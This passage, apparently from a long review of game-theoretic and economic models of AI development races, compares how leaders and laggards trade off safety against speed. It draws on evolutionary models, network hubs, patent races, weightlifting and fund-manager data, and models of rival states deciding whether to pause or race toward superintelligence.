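- If the slow developer is unsafe, the fast one also does better by being unsafe, because it gets 14.4 instead of 0.
- If the fast developer is unsafe, the slow one gets nothing either way.
- If the slow developer is safe, the fast one prefers to be safe when p exceeds 1 − 1/k, because it gets 48 instead of 14.4.

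An outcome where both developers act safely is unstable at any risk below 100 percent. Both acting unsafely is an equilibrium, and the fast developer doesn't act safely in any equilibrium. The slow developer eventually loses the race, but the threat that it might overtake is enough to make the leader abandon its precautions.

In this example, a small difference in speed is more dangerous than none. Two equal developers can both be safe at an 80 percent risk because each expects half the prize and could lose it by cutting corners, but a slower developer whose faster rival is safe expects no prize and so has nothing to lose. In the 2013 model, a tie is the most dangerous position because even a tiny cut in safety wins the race, whereas here a developer can cut corners only by accepting the whole 80 percent risk.

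Imitation leads to much the same result. Suppose many fast developers race against many slow ones, each group copies only its own members, and everyone starts out safe. Unsafe development spreads first among the slow developers and then among the fast ones. The slow developers then earn nothing whatever they do, so their choices drift at random. If more than 30 percent of them happen to become safe again, safety becomes the better choice for the fast developers, and the cycle can repeat. If developers rarely try new strategies on their own, this drift is slow and both groups are unsafe most of the time.

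The leader's response depends heavily on what happens to the prize after a disaster. Suppose the fast developer can still collect the prize if its unsafe rival fails. At v = 1.2, staying safe against an unsafe rival then earns 80 percent of 48, or 38.4, while cutting corners still earns only 14.4. The leader therefore stays safe even though the slow developer cuts corners. In this version, the leader stays safe whenever p exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 60 percent at k = 1.5.

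Market income gives the slow developer something to lose as well. With b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.2, a slow developer that shares the market with a safe rival earns 0.8 per round after paying for safety. In a race of 100 steps, this income is tiny compared with the prize, so mutual safety is stable only if the risk is above about 99.5 percent. In a race of 10,000 steps, a risk of 78 percent is enough.

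When v = 2, market income gives the slow developer a reason to care about safety even though it can't win. It earns 1.33 per round from the market, and safety costs 1, which is three quarters of that income but only three eighths of the fast developer's. The slow developer therefore prefers to be unsafe at any risk below about 81 percent, to save money. At a 70 percent risk, the fast developer still stays safe.

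Bova and colleagues mention that equilibria with one safe and one unsafe company are rare in their model, and that their evolutionary methods never select them. The companies in the model are identical and learn from one another. If fast and slow developers learn separately, the two groups can settle on different choices.

### Developers with unequal numbers of connections

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, study another kind of inequality. In the original model, any developer can race against any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues put developers on a network, where each one races only against the developers it is linked to and can copy only them. Its success is the sum of its earnings from these races.

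Cimpeanu and colleagues compare a fully connected population of 100 developers with three kinds of network. One is a square grid of 1,024 developers, each with four neighbours. The other two have 1,000 developers with four links on average, but a few developers, called hubs, have many more. In the Barabási–Albert network, newcomers tend to link to developers that already have many links. In the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin network, a newcomer links to both ends of an existing link, so a developer's rivals are often rivals of each other. For each type of network with hubs, the researchers average the results over ten networks, with 25 simulations on each.

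The grid made almost no difference. The networks with hubs greatly reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone of a short race, and the one whose developers had many rivals in common reduced it most. The improvement was greatest towards the upper end of the zone, at risks of 65 and 78 percent, where hubs were much safer than other developers. The network did not improve safety towards the lower end.

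The likely reason is that a hub's rivals copy it. With a risk of 60 percent, k = 1.5 and a prize worth 40 per month, a safe developer earns 20 against a safe rival. An unsafe developer earns 24 against a safe rival and 12 against an unsafe one. A hub with 50 safe rivals therefore earns 1,000 if it is safe and 1,200 if it is unsafe. But an unsafe hub earns more than any of its smaller rivals, so they start to copy it, and its income falls to 600 once they are all unsafe. A safe hub still earns 1,000 when its rivals copy it, so safe hubs do better over time.

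Consistent with this explanation, the effect almost disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, which they interpret as a cost of maintaining each link. The benefit of an unequal network therefore depends on hubs earning far more in total than everyone else.

Hubs don't always favour safety. In long races they tended to be unsafe, whether or not this was better for developers as a whole, and unsafe development sometimes became more common at levels of risk where all developers would have earned more by being safe.

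Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested the effect of having some developers always act safely, starting with the hubs, which are the developers with the most links. In the dilemma zone of a short race, making the hubs permanently safe sharply increased safety among the rest, while adding developers with fewer links had a smaller effect that soon levelled off. In long races, making just the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where developers would have earned more by taking risks. In a fully connected population, making 10 percent of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the others. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers.

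However, a developer with many connections isn't necessarily a leader in capability. A hub in this model needs as many steps as any other developer and has the same safe and unsafe speeds. It is in more races but has no advantage in any of them. A company that competes in ten markets and is behind in all of them could be a hub, while a lab with the most capable model and only two direct competitors would not be. The finding that hubs are often safer than other developers therefore doesn't show that leaders are safer than laggards.

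In another test, which comes closer to modelling a difference in speed, Cimpeanu and colleagues made a tenth of the hubs permanently safe and gave these hubs a bonus of 2B/W per round to represent faster development. In a separate version, the hubs instead received a subsidy so large that other developers would always want to copy them. Both changes improved safety only slightly. The subsidy worked better when the risk of disaster was low, and the extra speed worked better when it was high. But the extra speed took the form of higher earnings, so the test mainly shows the effect of making safe developers more attractive to copy, rather than what those developers do when they have a lead to protect.

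## Why competitors who are behind take risks: contests, sport and patent races

In the last example with unequal speeds, the slow developer cut corners because it was sure to lose to a safe rival. Economists had studied this incentive in sport, finance and industrial research long before anyone modelled an AI race. Their work suggests that a competitor who is behind will either take more risks or give up, depending on how far behind it is, what it costs to stay in the race, and whether it can still take the lead.

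### Choosing the spread of outcomes

Suppose two players compete, the better performance wins, and one player is behind by d on average. Suppose also that the difference between their performances follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation (spread) σ. The player who is behind then wins with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

If d = 1, the weaker player wins 16 percent of the time at σ = 1 and 31 percent at σ = 2. The leader's chance falls from 84 to 69 percent, so the leader prefers a small spread. As the spread grows, the weaker player's chance of winning approaches 50 percent but never reaches it.

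A gamble often lowers average performance as well as widening the spread. The last column of this table shows a gamble that doubles the spread but lowers the player's average by 0.5.

| Behind by | Chance of winning, σ = 1 | Chance of winning, σ = 2 | σ = 2, average lowered by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% | 31% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7% | 4% |

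Doubling the spread of a trailing player's results is worth it only if it lowers the player's average by less than d, the amount by which the player is behind. A player who is far behind will therefore accept gambles, poor on average, that a player only slightly behind would refuse.

The leader can do little to offset a rival's gamble by being careful itself. Suppose d = 1 and the two performances vary independently, each with a spread of 1. The combined spread is √2, and the weaker player wins 24 percent of the time. Raising its own spread to 2 increases its chance to 33 percent. Even if the leader eliminated all variation in its own performance, the weaker player would win 31 percent of the time.

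The time left also matters. *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 2009) models a contest in which the players control only the variance and whoever is ahead at a deadline wins. As the deadline approaches, ordinary luck is less likely to close the gap because it has less time to accumulate. For example, a player who is behind by 1, with a standard deviation of 1 per period, has a 31 percent chance of winning with four periods left but only 16 percent with one.

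### When a player who is behind avoids risk

In a race with no fixed end, a player has to consider how a gamble will affect its later position. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, find that patient players similarly play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

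Patience matters because of how the players earn their payoffs. Anderson and Cabral assume that each player receives a continuous payoff that depends on its position and has upper and lower limits. Call the current payoff u, the value of all future payoffs V, and the discount rate r. If the gap has no tendency to grow or shrink on average, then

rV = u + (σ²/2)V″,

where V″ measures how V curves as the player's position changes. More variance helps a player when V″ is positive, which means when rV is greater than u. Since rV is a weighted average of the payoffs the player expects, a player wants more variance when it expects to do better in the future than it is doing now. A patient player who is far behind is in this position, and a patient player who is far ahead is in the opposite one.

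An impatient player cares mainly about what happens next. Suppose a firm in second place earns 4 a month. A small gain in position would raise this to 5, and an equally small loss would lower it to 1. A gamble with even odds of each averages 3, less than the 4 it earns now, so an impatient firm refuses it despite being behind. Leaders aren't always cautious either, since Anderson and Cabral give a condition under which both players take risks.

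A player who is behind can also gamble by taking a different approach from the leader. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, models players who choose how to allocate a given amount of resources. The laggard chooses a less promising path because its results will be less correlated with the leader's. If it copied the leader's approach, the two would tend to succeed and fail together, and the gap would remain.

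For example, suppose each competitor's performance has a spread of 1 and the laggard is behind by 1. If the correlation between the two performances is 0.875, the laggard wins 2 percent of the time. If it instead takes an unrelated path that lowers its average by 0.2, it wins 20 percent of the time. Taking more risk can therefore improve a laggard's chance of winning, but the lower average also widens the expected gap, which Cabral calls increasing dominance.

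### Why a laggard may give up

In the models above, players can stay in the race for free. But research is expensive, so a firm that expects to lose can save money by leaving. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that even a tiny lead can make a rival leave.

In their simplest model, two firms pay the same running costs, and each becomes more likely to make the discovery as it gains experience. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to expect a profit from researching alone, but not for both to expect one if they research from start to finish. One firm starts slightly earlier. If both continued, it would be the first with enough experience to expect a profit from staying, even against an active rival. The later firm would still expect a loss, so it would then leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one leaves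 immediately.

The follower drops out of the race even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's. It stays in only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues call this kind of overtaking "leapfrogging" and describe two ways it can happen.

In a patent race that requires a preliminary discovery before development can start, the less experienced firm may get lucky and make that discovery first. The former leader may then drop out.

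The other is secrecy. Suppose that in each period a firm can pay 1 to advance one step or 3 to advance two, and it sees its rival's progress only after the period ends. The patent is worth 10. If both firms finish in the same period, the one with more total steps gets the patent. If they have the same number, each has an even chance of getting it.

Suppose the leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader were sure to take the cheap single step, the follower could pay 3 for a tie worth 5. If the leader were sure to take two steps, the follower would give up. In equilibrium, each firm therefore randomizes. The leader takes two steps 40 percent of the time and one step otherwise, and the follower takes two steps 40 percent of the time and gives up otherwise.

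A follower with three steps left can't catch up before the leader responds, so it drops out and the leader continues at the cheaper pace. The sooner rivals can see each other's progress, the smaller the maximum gap at which a follower will keep competing. As the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough to make the follower drop out.

Leapfrogging connects the research on giving up with the research on gambling, because a risky move can create a chance to overtake. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a contest with such moves. A follower that isn't far behind stays in, hoping that a risky move will let it catch up. If the variance of the risky move shrinks to zero, a tiny lead is again enough to drive the follower out. By contrast, the paper says that in a group of earlier models, including Harris and Vickers (1987), the follower stays in but tends to fall further behind.

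These results suggest that risk-taking should rise as a player falls behind, then decline once the player is far behind. In the first table, doubling the spread without lowering the average raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points for a player behind by 1, but by less than 1 for a player behind by 5. If gambling or staying in the race has even a modest fixed cost, the second player has little reason to do either.

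### Weightlifters who are behind

Weightlifting provides unusually direct evidence of risk-taking because athletes announce the weight they intend to lift. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two types of lift, and the best successful lift of each type counts towards the total. A heavier weight is a bigger gamble because it adds more to the total if the athlete lifts it, but the athlete is more likely to fail.

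Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, collected 41,550 observations of 3,763 weightlifters from the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. They examined how the weight each athlete announced changed as his or her rank changed during a single competition. Comparing leaders with laggards directly would be misleading, because stronger athletes lift more and also tend to rank higher. They also accounted for the athlete's previous announcement and whether that lift had succeeded.

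Athletes took the least risk in first place. They announced heavier weights as their rank dropped towards sixth, then lighter ones below that, and from about 17th place their announcements no longer differed significantly from a leader's. Athletes announced at least 1.8 kg more in sixth place than in first, according to the estimates that best account for the effect of earlier results on later ranks. A simpler method put the difference at 0.7 to 0.9 kg. For comparison, the average announcement rises by about 3 kg from one attempt to the next.

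The details also fit an explanation based on incentives. Neighbouring ranks differed most between first and second place and between third and fourth, the cutoff for a medal. Athletes announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less in the opposite case.

These risks were modest, since each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, and 1.8 kg lowered it by about 2. Rank had a larger effect on performance. At the same weight, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero tentatively attribute this to the pressure of leading, and mention similar results from competitive diving.

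The pattern doesn't appear in every sport. *Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two Stage Tournaments* tests whether competitors who are behind take more risks in the final stage because they have nothing to lose. Data from professional teams in a two-stage contest with clear incentives don't support this prediction.

### Fund managers who are behind at mid-year

Mutual funds compete for investors' money, and the best performers over a calendar year attract a disproportionate share of it. According to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), this gives managers who are behind a reason to take more risk in the second half of the year. A large gain could put them near the top, while a further loss may not cost them much new money.

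*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) compared the volatility of returns in the first and second halves of the year for 334 growth-oriented American mutual funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility more than funds that were winning.

Later researchers disputed both the finding and its explanation. Some found that behaviour changed over time, and that leading funds raised their risk between 1997 and 2003 to stay ahead. Economists have shown that leaders may rationally choose more volatile portfolios than laggards when funds can't bet on falling prices by selling borrowed shares.

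Part of the original pattern may also be statistical. Low-risk funds tend to earn less on average, so many of them will be among the losers at mid-year. If their risk was unusually low in the first half, it will probably move back toward normal in the second, whatever their managers are trying to do. The weightlifting evidence is stronger because athletes announce what they intend to lift, while fund managers' choices have to be inferred from results.

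### How much of this applies to AI developers

A developer that is behind can also have an incentive to gamble on safety. Suppose skipping precautions raises a developer's average performance by 0.5 but creates a 40 percent chance of a disaster that destroys its project. With σ = 1, a developer that is behind by 1 would raise its chance of winning from 15.9 to 18.5 percent by skipping precautions. The leader would lower its chance from 84 to 56 percent by doing the same, so only the laggard would gain.

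The risk of a failed lift is private, because failure harms only the athlete and helps rivals. If the disaster in this example is private too, the leader's chance of winning falls by just 2.6 percentage points, exactly what the laggard gains. If it is shared and destroys both projects, the laggard still gains only 2.6 points, but the leader's chance of getting the prize falls by about 43 points, from 84 to 41 percent.

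Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model research in which a disaster would wipe out every firm's payoffs and the danger ends only when all firms have stopped. They find that the risk rises when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A similar delay in the 1983 patent-race model only kept a follower competing, but here the continued competition can endanger everyone.

A laggard with something to lose is less tempted to take risks, as in the evolutionary race with market income. In the example above, an extra loss worth just 7 percent of the prize, such as lost customers or a damaged reputation, would make skipping precautions a bad choice for the laggard. Revenue can also keep a company in a race that it would leave in the patent models, so a lagging AI developer may neither give up nor gamble with safety.

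Taking a bold risk is different from taking an unsafe one. A lagging lab could try an unusual research approach that will probably fail, and lose only time and money if it does, like the laggard in Cabral's model of different paths. It could also skip safety tests to release a product sooner, which might bring a fairly predictable gain in speed and a small chance of severe harm. The lifters and fund managers were choosing how ambitious to be, so their behaviour is better evidence that laggards will make bold research bets than that they will neglect precautions. Laboratory experiments framed as AI races test the choice between safe and unsafe development more directly.

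## Two models of rival states in which a laggard may gamble

States can have even stronger reasons than companies to fear second place, because they may see a rival's new technology as a threat to their security. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that the laggard most likely to gamble is very hostile and close enough to the leader to have a real chance of winning. A laggard that is far behind does not gamble. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues find instead that a laggard may race however far behind it is, even while the leader pauses. The results differ mainly because a state in the second model can cause a disaster only if it wins.

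### Waiting, deploying a safer version or deploying a stronger one

Stafford and colleagues model two states that compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, such as a military application of AI. Both states suffer if a disaster occurs, such as a crisis that escalates by accident or the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and each knows the other's level. In every period, both decide at the same time whether to deploy the technology or wait. If the period ends without a winner or a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so a laggard can catch up by luck.

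A state's knowledge limits how strong a version it can deploy. Stronger versions are more likely to win, but a state takes a higher risk when it deploys the strongest version it can build, because it has had less time to understand it:

| Knowledge | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | higher risk | not available |
| **Level 2** | lower risk | higher risk |

A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without any risk of failure or disaster. If both states reach level 3 at the same time, each has an even chance of winning.

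Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1. These are the payoffs from the 2013 model, each lowered by 1, and e is still enmity. Because e is always below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

### When the laggard gambles

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on enmity and capability. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If neither deploys now, the leader will master the technology first and win safely. If the laggard catches up, each state has an even chance of mastering it first. Deploying the weaker version now wins 30 percent of the time, and the chance that it causes a disaster is 10 percent for a state at level 1 and 1 percent for a state at level 2.

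At e = 0.5, a laggard that waits is sure to lose, which is worth −0.5. If it deploys once, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 percent chance of failing and then losing. Deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.4, so the laggard gambles.

If the same state catches up, waiting is worth −0.25, because it has an even chance of winning without taking any risk. Deploying the stronger version, which has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, is worth about −0.23. Deploying the weaker version is worth −0.01 − 0.69 × 0.25, or about −0.18. The state therefore still deploys, but it chooses the weaker version, which carries a tenth of the risk.

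In this example, a laggard with a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster gambles if

e > d/(w + d).

With w = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the laggard gambles if e is above 0.25. A laggard that is far behind has weaker technology, so it is less likely to win. If its chance of winning, w, is only 0.05 and d is still 0.1, it gambles only if e is above 0.67.

The table shows four cases. The stronger version is always 10 percentage points more likely to win than the weaker one.

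| Chance that the weaker version wins | Enmity | Laggard's choice while behind | Its choice after catching up | Effect of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | deploys, 10% risk | deploys safer version, 1% risk | risk falls |
| 30% | 0.2 | waits | deploys safer version, 1% risk | risk rises |
| 5% | 0.5 | waits | deploys safer version, 1% risk | risk rises |
| 30% | 0.05 | waits | waits | no change |

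Stafford and colleagues report the same pattern in the full model. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard that is both very hostile and fairly capable cuts corners while it is behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one.

When the full model has several equilibria, these results from Stafford and colleagues describe the one with the lowest risk of disaster. Real states might end up in a worse one.

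A laggard's gamble can also make the leader less careful. In the first row of the table, a leader that waits while the laggard deploys has a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 30 percent chance of losing, so its expected payoff is −0.25. If the leader also deploys its own, safer version, and each state is equally likely to go first, its expected payoff is about −0.22. So it deploys, although it would have waited for full mastery if the laggard had waited too.

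The leader's recklessness can reduce the total risk. In this example, the leader has just under a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster itself, but the total risk falls from 10 percent to about 9 because the leader sometimes wins before the laggard can try. In the 2013 model, a leader cuts corners only to avoid losing, while here it also wants to end the race before its rival causes a disaster that would harm both. That second motive disappears if the risk is private, but the main results still hold.

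Outsiders could reduce the risk from a capable and hostile laggard by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. Either policy could backfire if the outsiders misjudged the laggard's hostility or capability. Reducing enmity is safer because it never increases the risk in the best case.

*The IAEA Solution*, a companion model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, meaning neither side gains by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the capability gap is within certain limits.

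### How safer technology can lead to riskier use

Risk compensation means taking more risks because an activity has become safer. In an AI race, it can cancel some or all of the benefit of safety research.

In the earlier example, the two states at level 2 with e = 0.5 deploy the weaker version, which has a 1 percent risk, because the stronger one has a 10 percent risk. If researchers cut the stronger version's risk to 3 percent, deploying it is worth about −0.17, compared with −0.18 for the weaker version, so the states switch. The risk of each attempt then rises from 1 percent to 3 percent, even though the stronger version has become much safer.

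The same research can lead a laggard to start gambling. If the risk of the version it can deploy falls from 10 percent to 3, the enmity needed for a gamble falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A moderately hostile laggard with e = 0.2 would wait at a 10 percent risk but deploy at 3 percent.

By contrast, if the states are already using their riskiest versions, making those versions safer simply reduces the danger. With e close to 1, the two states at level 2 would have deployed the stronger version from the start, and the research would have cut the risk from 10 percent to 3 percent. Stafford and colleagues find that risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety research when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies.

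Safety research still helps if the improvement is large enough. Research on the weaker version also helps, since it gives states less reason to choose the stronger one. But a small improvement to a technology that everyone currently considers too dangerous to use could be worse than no improvement. The effect depends on states knowing the risks. A state that underestimates the danger might already be using the stronger version, in which case making it safer would help.

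### A laggard that races while the leader pauses

Roussel and colleagues use a model in which two states compete to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Each state chooses once whether to pause or race. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system.

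Besides the gap Δ, the model depends on three quantities:

- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to win than to lose if nothing goes wrong. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a disaster would be compared with the value of a safe win. At C = 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck affects who wins.

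If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is 88 percent when σ = 0.1 and the capability gap Δ is 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses cuts its safety level by 0.15, which has the same effect on its chance of winning as gaining 0.15 in capability. A laggard that is 0.2 behind therefore competes as if it were 0.05 behind when it races and the leader pauses.

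| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning if both pause | If only the laggard races | Risk of disaster if only the laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

If both race, the risk is 15 percent at any gap.

Roussel and colleagues identify four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause, and in Preemption, it is for both to race. Trust has two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race, so a state pauses only if it expects its rival to pause too. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

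The leader accepts Subversion because racing would be more dangerous. If the gap is 0.2, C is 3 and W is 1, a leader that pauses while the laggard races wins 62 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster is 5.7 percent. If the leader races too, it wins 88 percent of the time, but the risk rises to 15 percent. Pausing is worth about 0.45 to the leader, compared with about 0.30 for racing.

### How bad a disaster would have to be to deter each side

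The laggard's choice against a pausing leader is easiest to work out when W = 1, so that losing safely is worth 0. Let p be the laggard's chance of winning if it pauses and q its chance if it races. Pausing is worth p. Racing is worth q(0.85 − 0.15C), because a racing winner succeeds 85 percent of the time and loses control 15 percent of the time. The laggard prefers to pause if

C > (0.85 − p/q)/0.15.

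At a gap of 0.2, p/q is about 0.32, so C must be above 3.6. This threshold depends on the factor by which racing multiplies the laggard's chance of winning, which is 1.6 at parity, 3.2 at a gap of 0.2 and 4.4 at a gap of 0.5. A disaster therefore has to be worse to deter a laggard that is further behind.

The same method gives the cost that would make the leader pause while the laggard races. This cost falls quickly as the gap grows, because the leader is then likely to win even if it pauses.

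| Gap | Cost that makes the laggard pause if the leader pauses | Cost that makes the leader pause if the laggard races | Outcome as C rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Preemption, then Trust, then Safe Harmony |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | Preemption, then Trust, then Safe Harmony |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | Preemption, then Subversion, then Safe Harmony |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 0 | Subversion, then Safe Harmony |

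At C = 3, for example, two equal states are in Trust, where both could pause and neither would have a reason to race. With a gap of 0.2, they are in Subversion, and the laggard would break any agreement to pause.

Subversion replaces Trust at a lead of 0.134, which is close to the 0.15 boost a state gets from racing. When the lead is smaller, the laggard can fairly easily overtake a leader that pauses, so the leader tends to race if the laggard does.

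A disaster must be much worse to make a state pause when its rival is racing. If the leader races, the laggard pauses only if C is above 8.9 at parity, 16 at a gap of 0.2 and 19 at a gap of 0.5. Pausing then achieves little, since the leader will probably win and could lose control of its own system. If the laggard pauses, however, the leader would pause too at a gap of 0.2 or more, even if C were 0.

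A racing laggard can therefore make the leader less careful, but not if the gap is large enough. At a gap of 0.2, the leader responds by racing if C is below 1.4 and otherwise keeps pausing. At a gap of 0.5, it always pauses. In the 2013 model, too, a large enough lead makes the leader fully safe.

The cost of lost control and the winner's advantage matter only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which is the enmity e of the 2013 model on a different scale. Letting a disaster be worse than winning is good, which Roussel and colleagues present as a difference from that model, amounts to assuming a lower enmity. If the leader pauses, the laggard also pauses when e is below 0.39 at parity, 0.22 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.19 at a gap of 0.5. A laggard with low enough enmity therefore doesn't race at any gap, much as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

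Greater uncertainty also makes the laggard more willing to pause. At σ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, racing raises its chance of winning only from 40 to 47.5 percent. A cost of 0.03 is then enough to deter it from racing, compared with 3.6 at σ = 0.1.

Nobody knows the true value of C, so states will act on their estimates of it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the model by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that experts, the public and policymakers have come to see losing control of ASI as more costly. It adds that current investment suggests the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs, and that the model doesn't predict a pause. The evidence for a change in attitudes comes mainly from surveys, open letters and new government institutions. None of it measures how a state would compare a disaster with losing to a rival, the comparison that determines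 C and W.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) offers a less hopeful view. It suggests that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. The model's 15 percent risk is in that range, and officials who thought this way would have a high W relative to C.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and argues that no cost would deter states from racing, because a shared catastrophe cancels out of every player's choice. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can reduce the danger by pausing, so the catastrophe doesn't cancel out and a high C does deter racing.

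### Why the models disagree about a distant laggard

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that deploys can cause a disaster even if it had little chance of winning. As it falls further behind, the likely benefit of a gamble shrinks but the danger doesn't, so the laggard eventually gives up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a laggard with a 3 percent chance of winning has less than half a percent chance of causing one. The danger shrinks along with the benefit, and the laggard keeps racing because it has little to lose.

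Changing this assumption alone makes the distant laggard in the second model give up. Suppose that a racing laggard has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster whether it wins or loses. With W = 1 and a pausing leader, racing is then worth 0.85q − 0.15C. The following table shows how large C must be to deter the laggard under each assumption. The values are calculations based on the model, not published results.

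| Gap | Only the winner can cause a disaster | A racing laggard can cause one even if it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

In the last column, the laggard is hardest to deter at a gap of 0.1. If C were 1.5, it would pause at parity, race when slightly behind and pause again when further behind. This is close to the pattern in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a laggard gambles only if it is behind but still capable.

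The better assumption depends on the kind of disaster. A military AI system that wrongly reports an attack could start a war even if the state using it is well behind, and thieves can steal a dangerous tool from a laggard. For these disasters, the last column is more realistic. If the danger is losing control of a superintelligence, a laggard may be unable to cause it until it has built one, and by then the leader may already have won. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might still build its own superintelligence, which would add to the risk.

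The distant laggard's reason to race is also very weak. At a gap of 0.5 and C = 3, racing is worth only 0.005 more to it than pausing, or half a percent of the value of winning. The model subtracts nothing from a state's payoff for racing. If it subtracted even 1 percent of the value of winning, this laggard would stop racing, much like the firms in the patent-race models that drop out when they are too far behind. At a gap of 0.2, the benefit of racing is about 3 percent of the value of winning, so the laggard would still race after the same deduction.

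However, a distant laggard could be far more dangerous if it were allowed to be more reckless. Roussel and colleagues' main example fixes the safety level of a racing state at 0.85, which limits how much ground a laggard can make up. If racing meant a safety level of 0.5 instead, a laggard that was 0.5 behind could raise its chance of winning from 0.7 percent to 50 percent by racing against a pausing leader. The risk of disaster would be 25 percent instead of 0.4 percent. With W = 1, the laggard would take this gamble if C were below about 1. The result that a distant laggard is almost harmless therefore depends on a limit to how much speed it can gain by dropping precautions.

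Finally, a "pause" in Roussel and colleagues' model is a race in which both states take full precautions. One of them still wins, probably the leader, so a laggard that agrees to pause is accepting a likely defeat. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a mutual pause means that nobody builds ASI. If one side then builds it alone, it either wins or causes a disaster. Breaking the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below a certain limit, which is the same for both sides, whichever would have been favoured in a race. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to make both prefer to keep pausing.

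This difference matters for any agreement between unequal rivals. If they agree only to develop ASI carefully, the leader keeps its advantage and the laggard has a reason to cheat. If they agree to stop, and each can check that the other has stopped, the laggard no longer has to choose between gambling and losing.

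## A model in which the most reckless developer sets the level for all

If a losing developer can still cause a disaster, a careful leader can't make the race safe on its own. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes the extreme case, in which the least careful developer alone determines the risk. In his model, every developer ends up taking the same level of precaution, even if some want to win far more than others.

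### How looseness affects strength and danger

Each player chooses a looseness, x, which measures how little it restrains its technology. This is the opposite of the safety level s in other models. For an AI developer, x could measure how much it lets its system do independently. A looser system is stronger, but beyond some unknown limit it causes a catastrophe that harms every player.

The risk depends only on the highest looseness, x, that any developer chooses. F(x) is the probability that a looseness of x is enough to cause the catastrophe. If three developers choose 2, 3 and 5, the risk is F(5), the same as if all three chose 5.

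If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. A player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of x^α for all players, where α measures how much differences in x matter. At α = 3, a player with looseness 4 beats a rival with looseness 6 about 23 percent of the time.

A catastrophe is worth −1, losing is worth 0 and winning is worth π, so a player with π = 0.1 considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. This corresponds to an enmity of only about 0.09 in the 2013 model.

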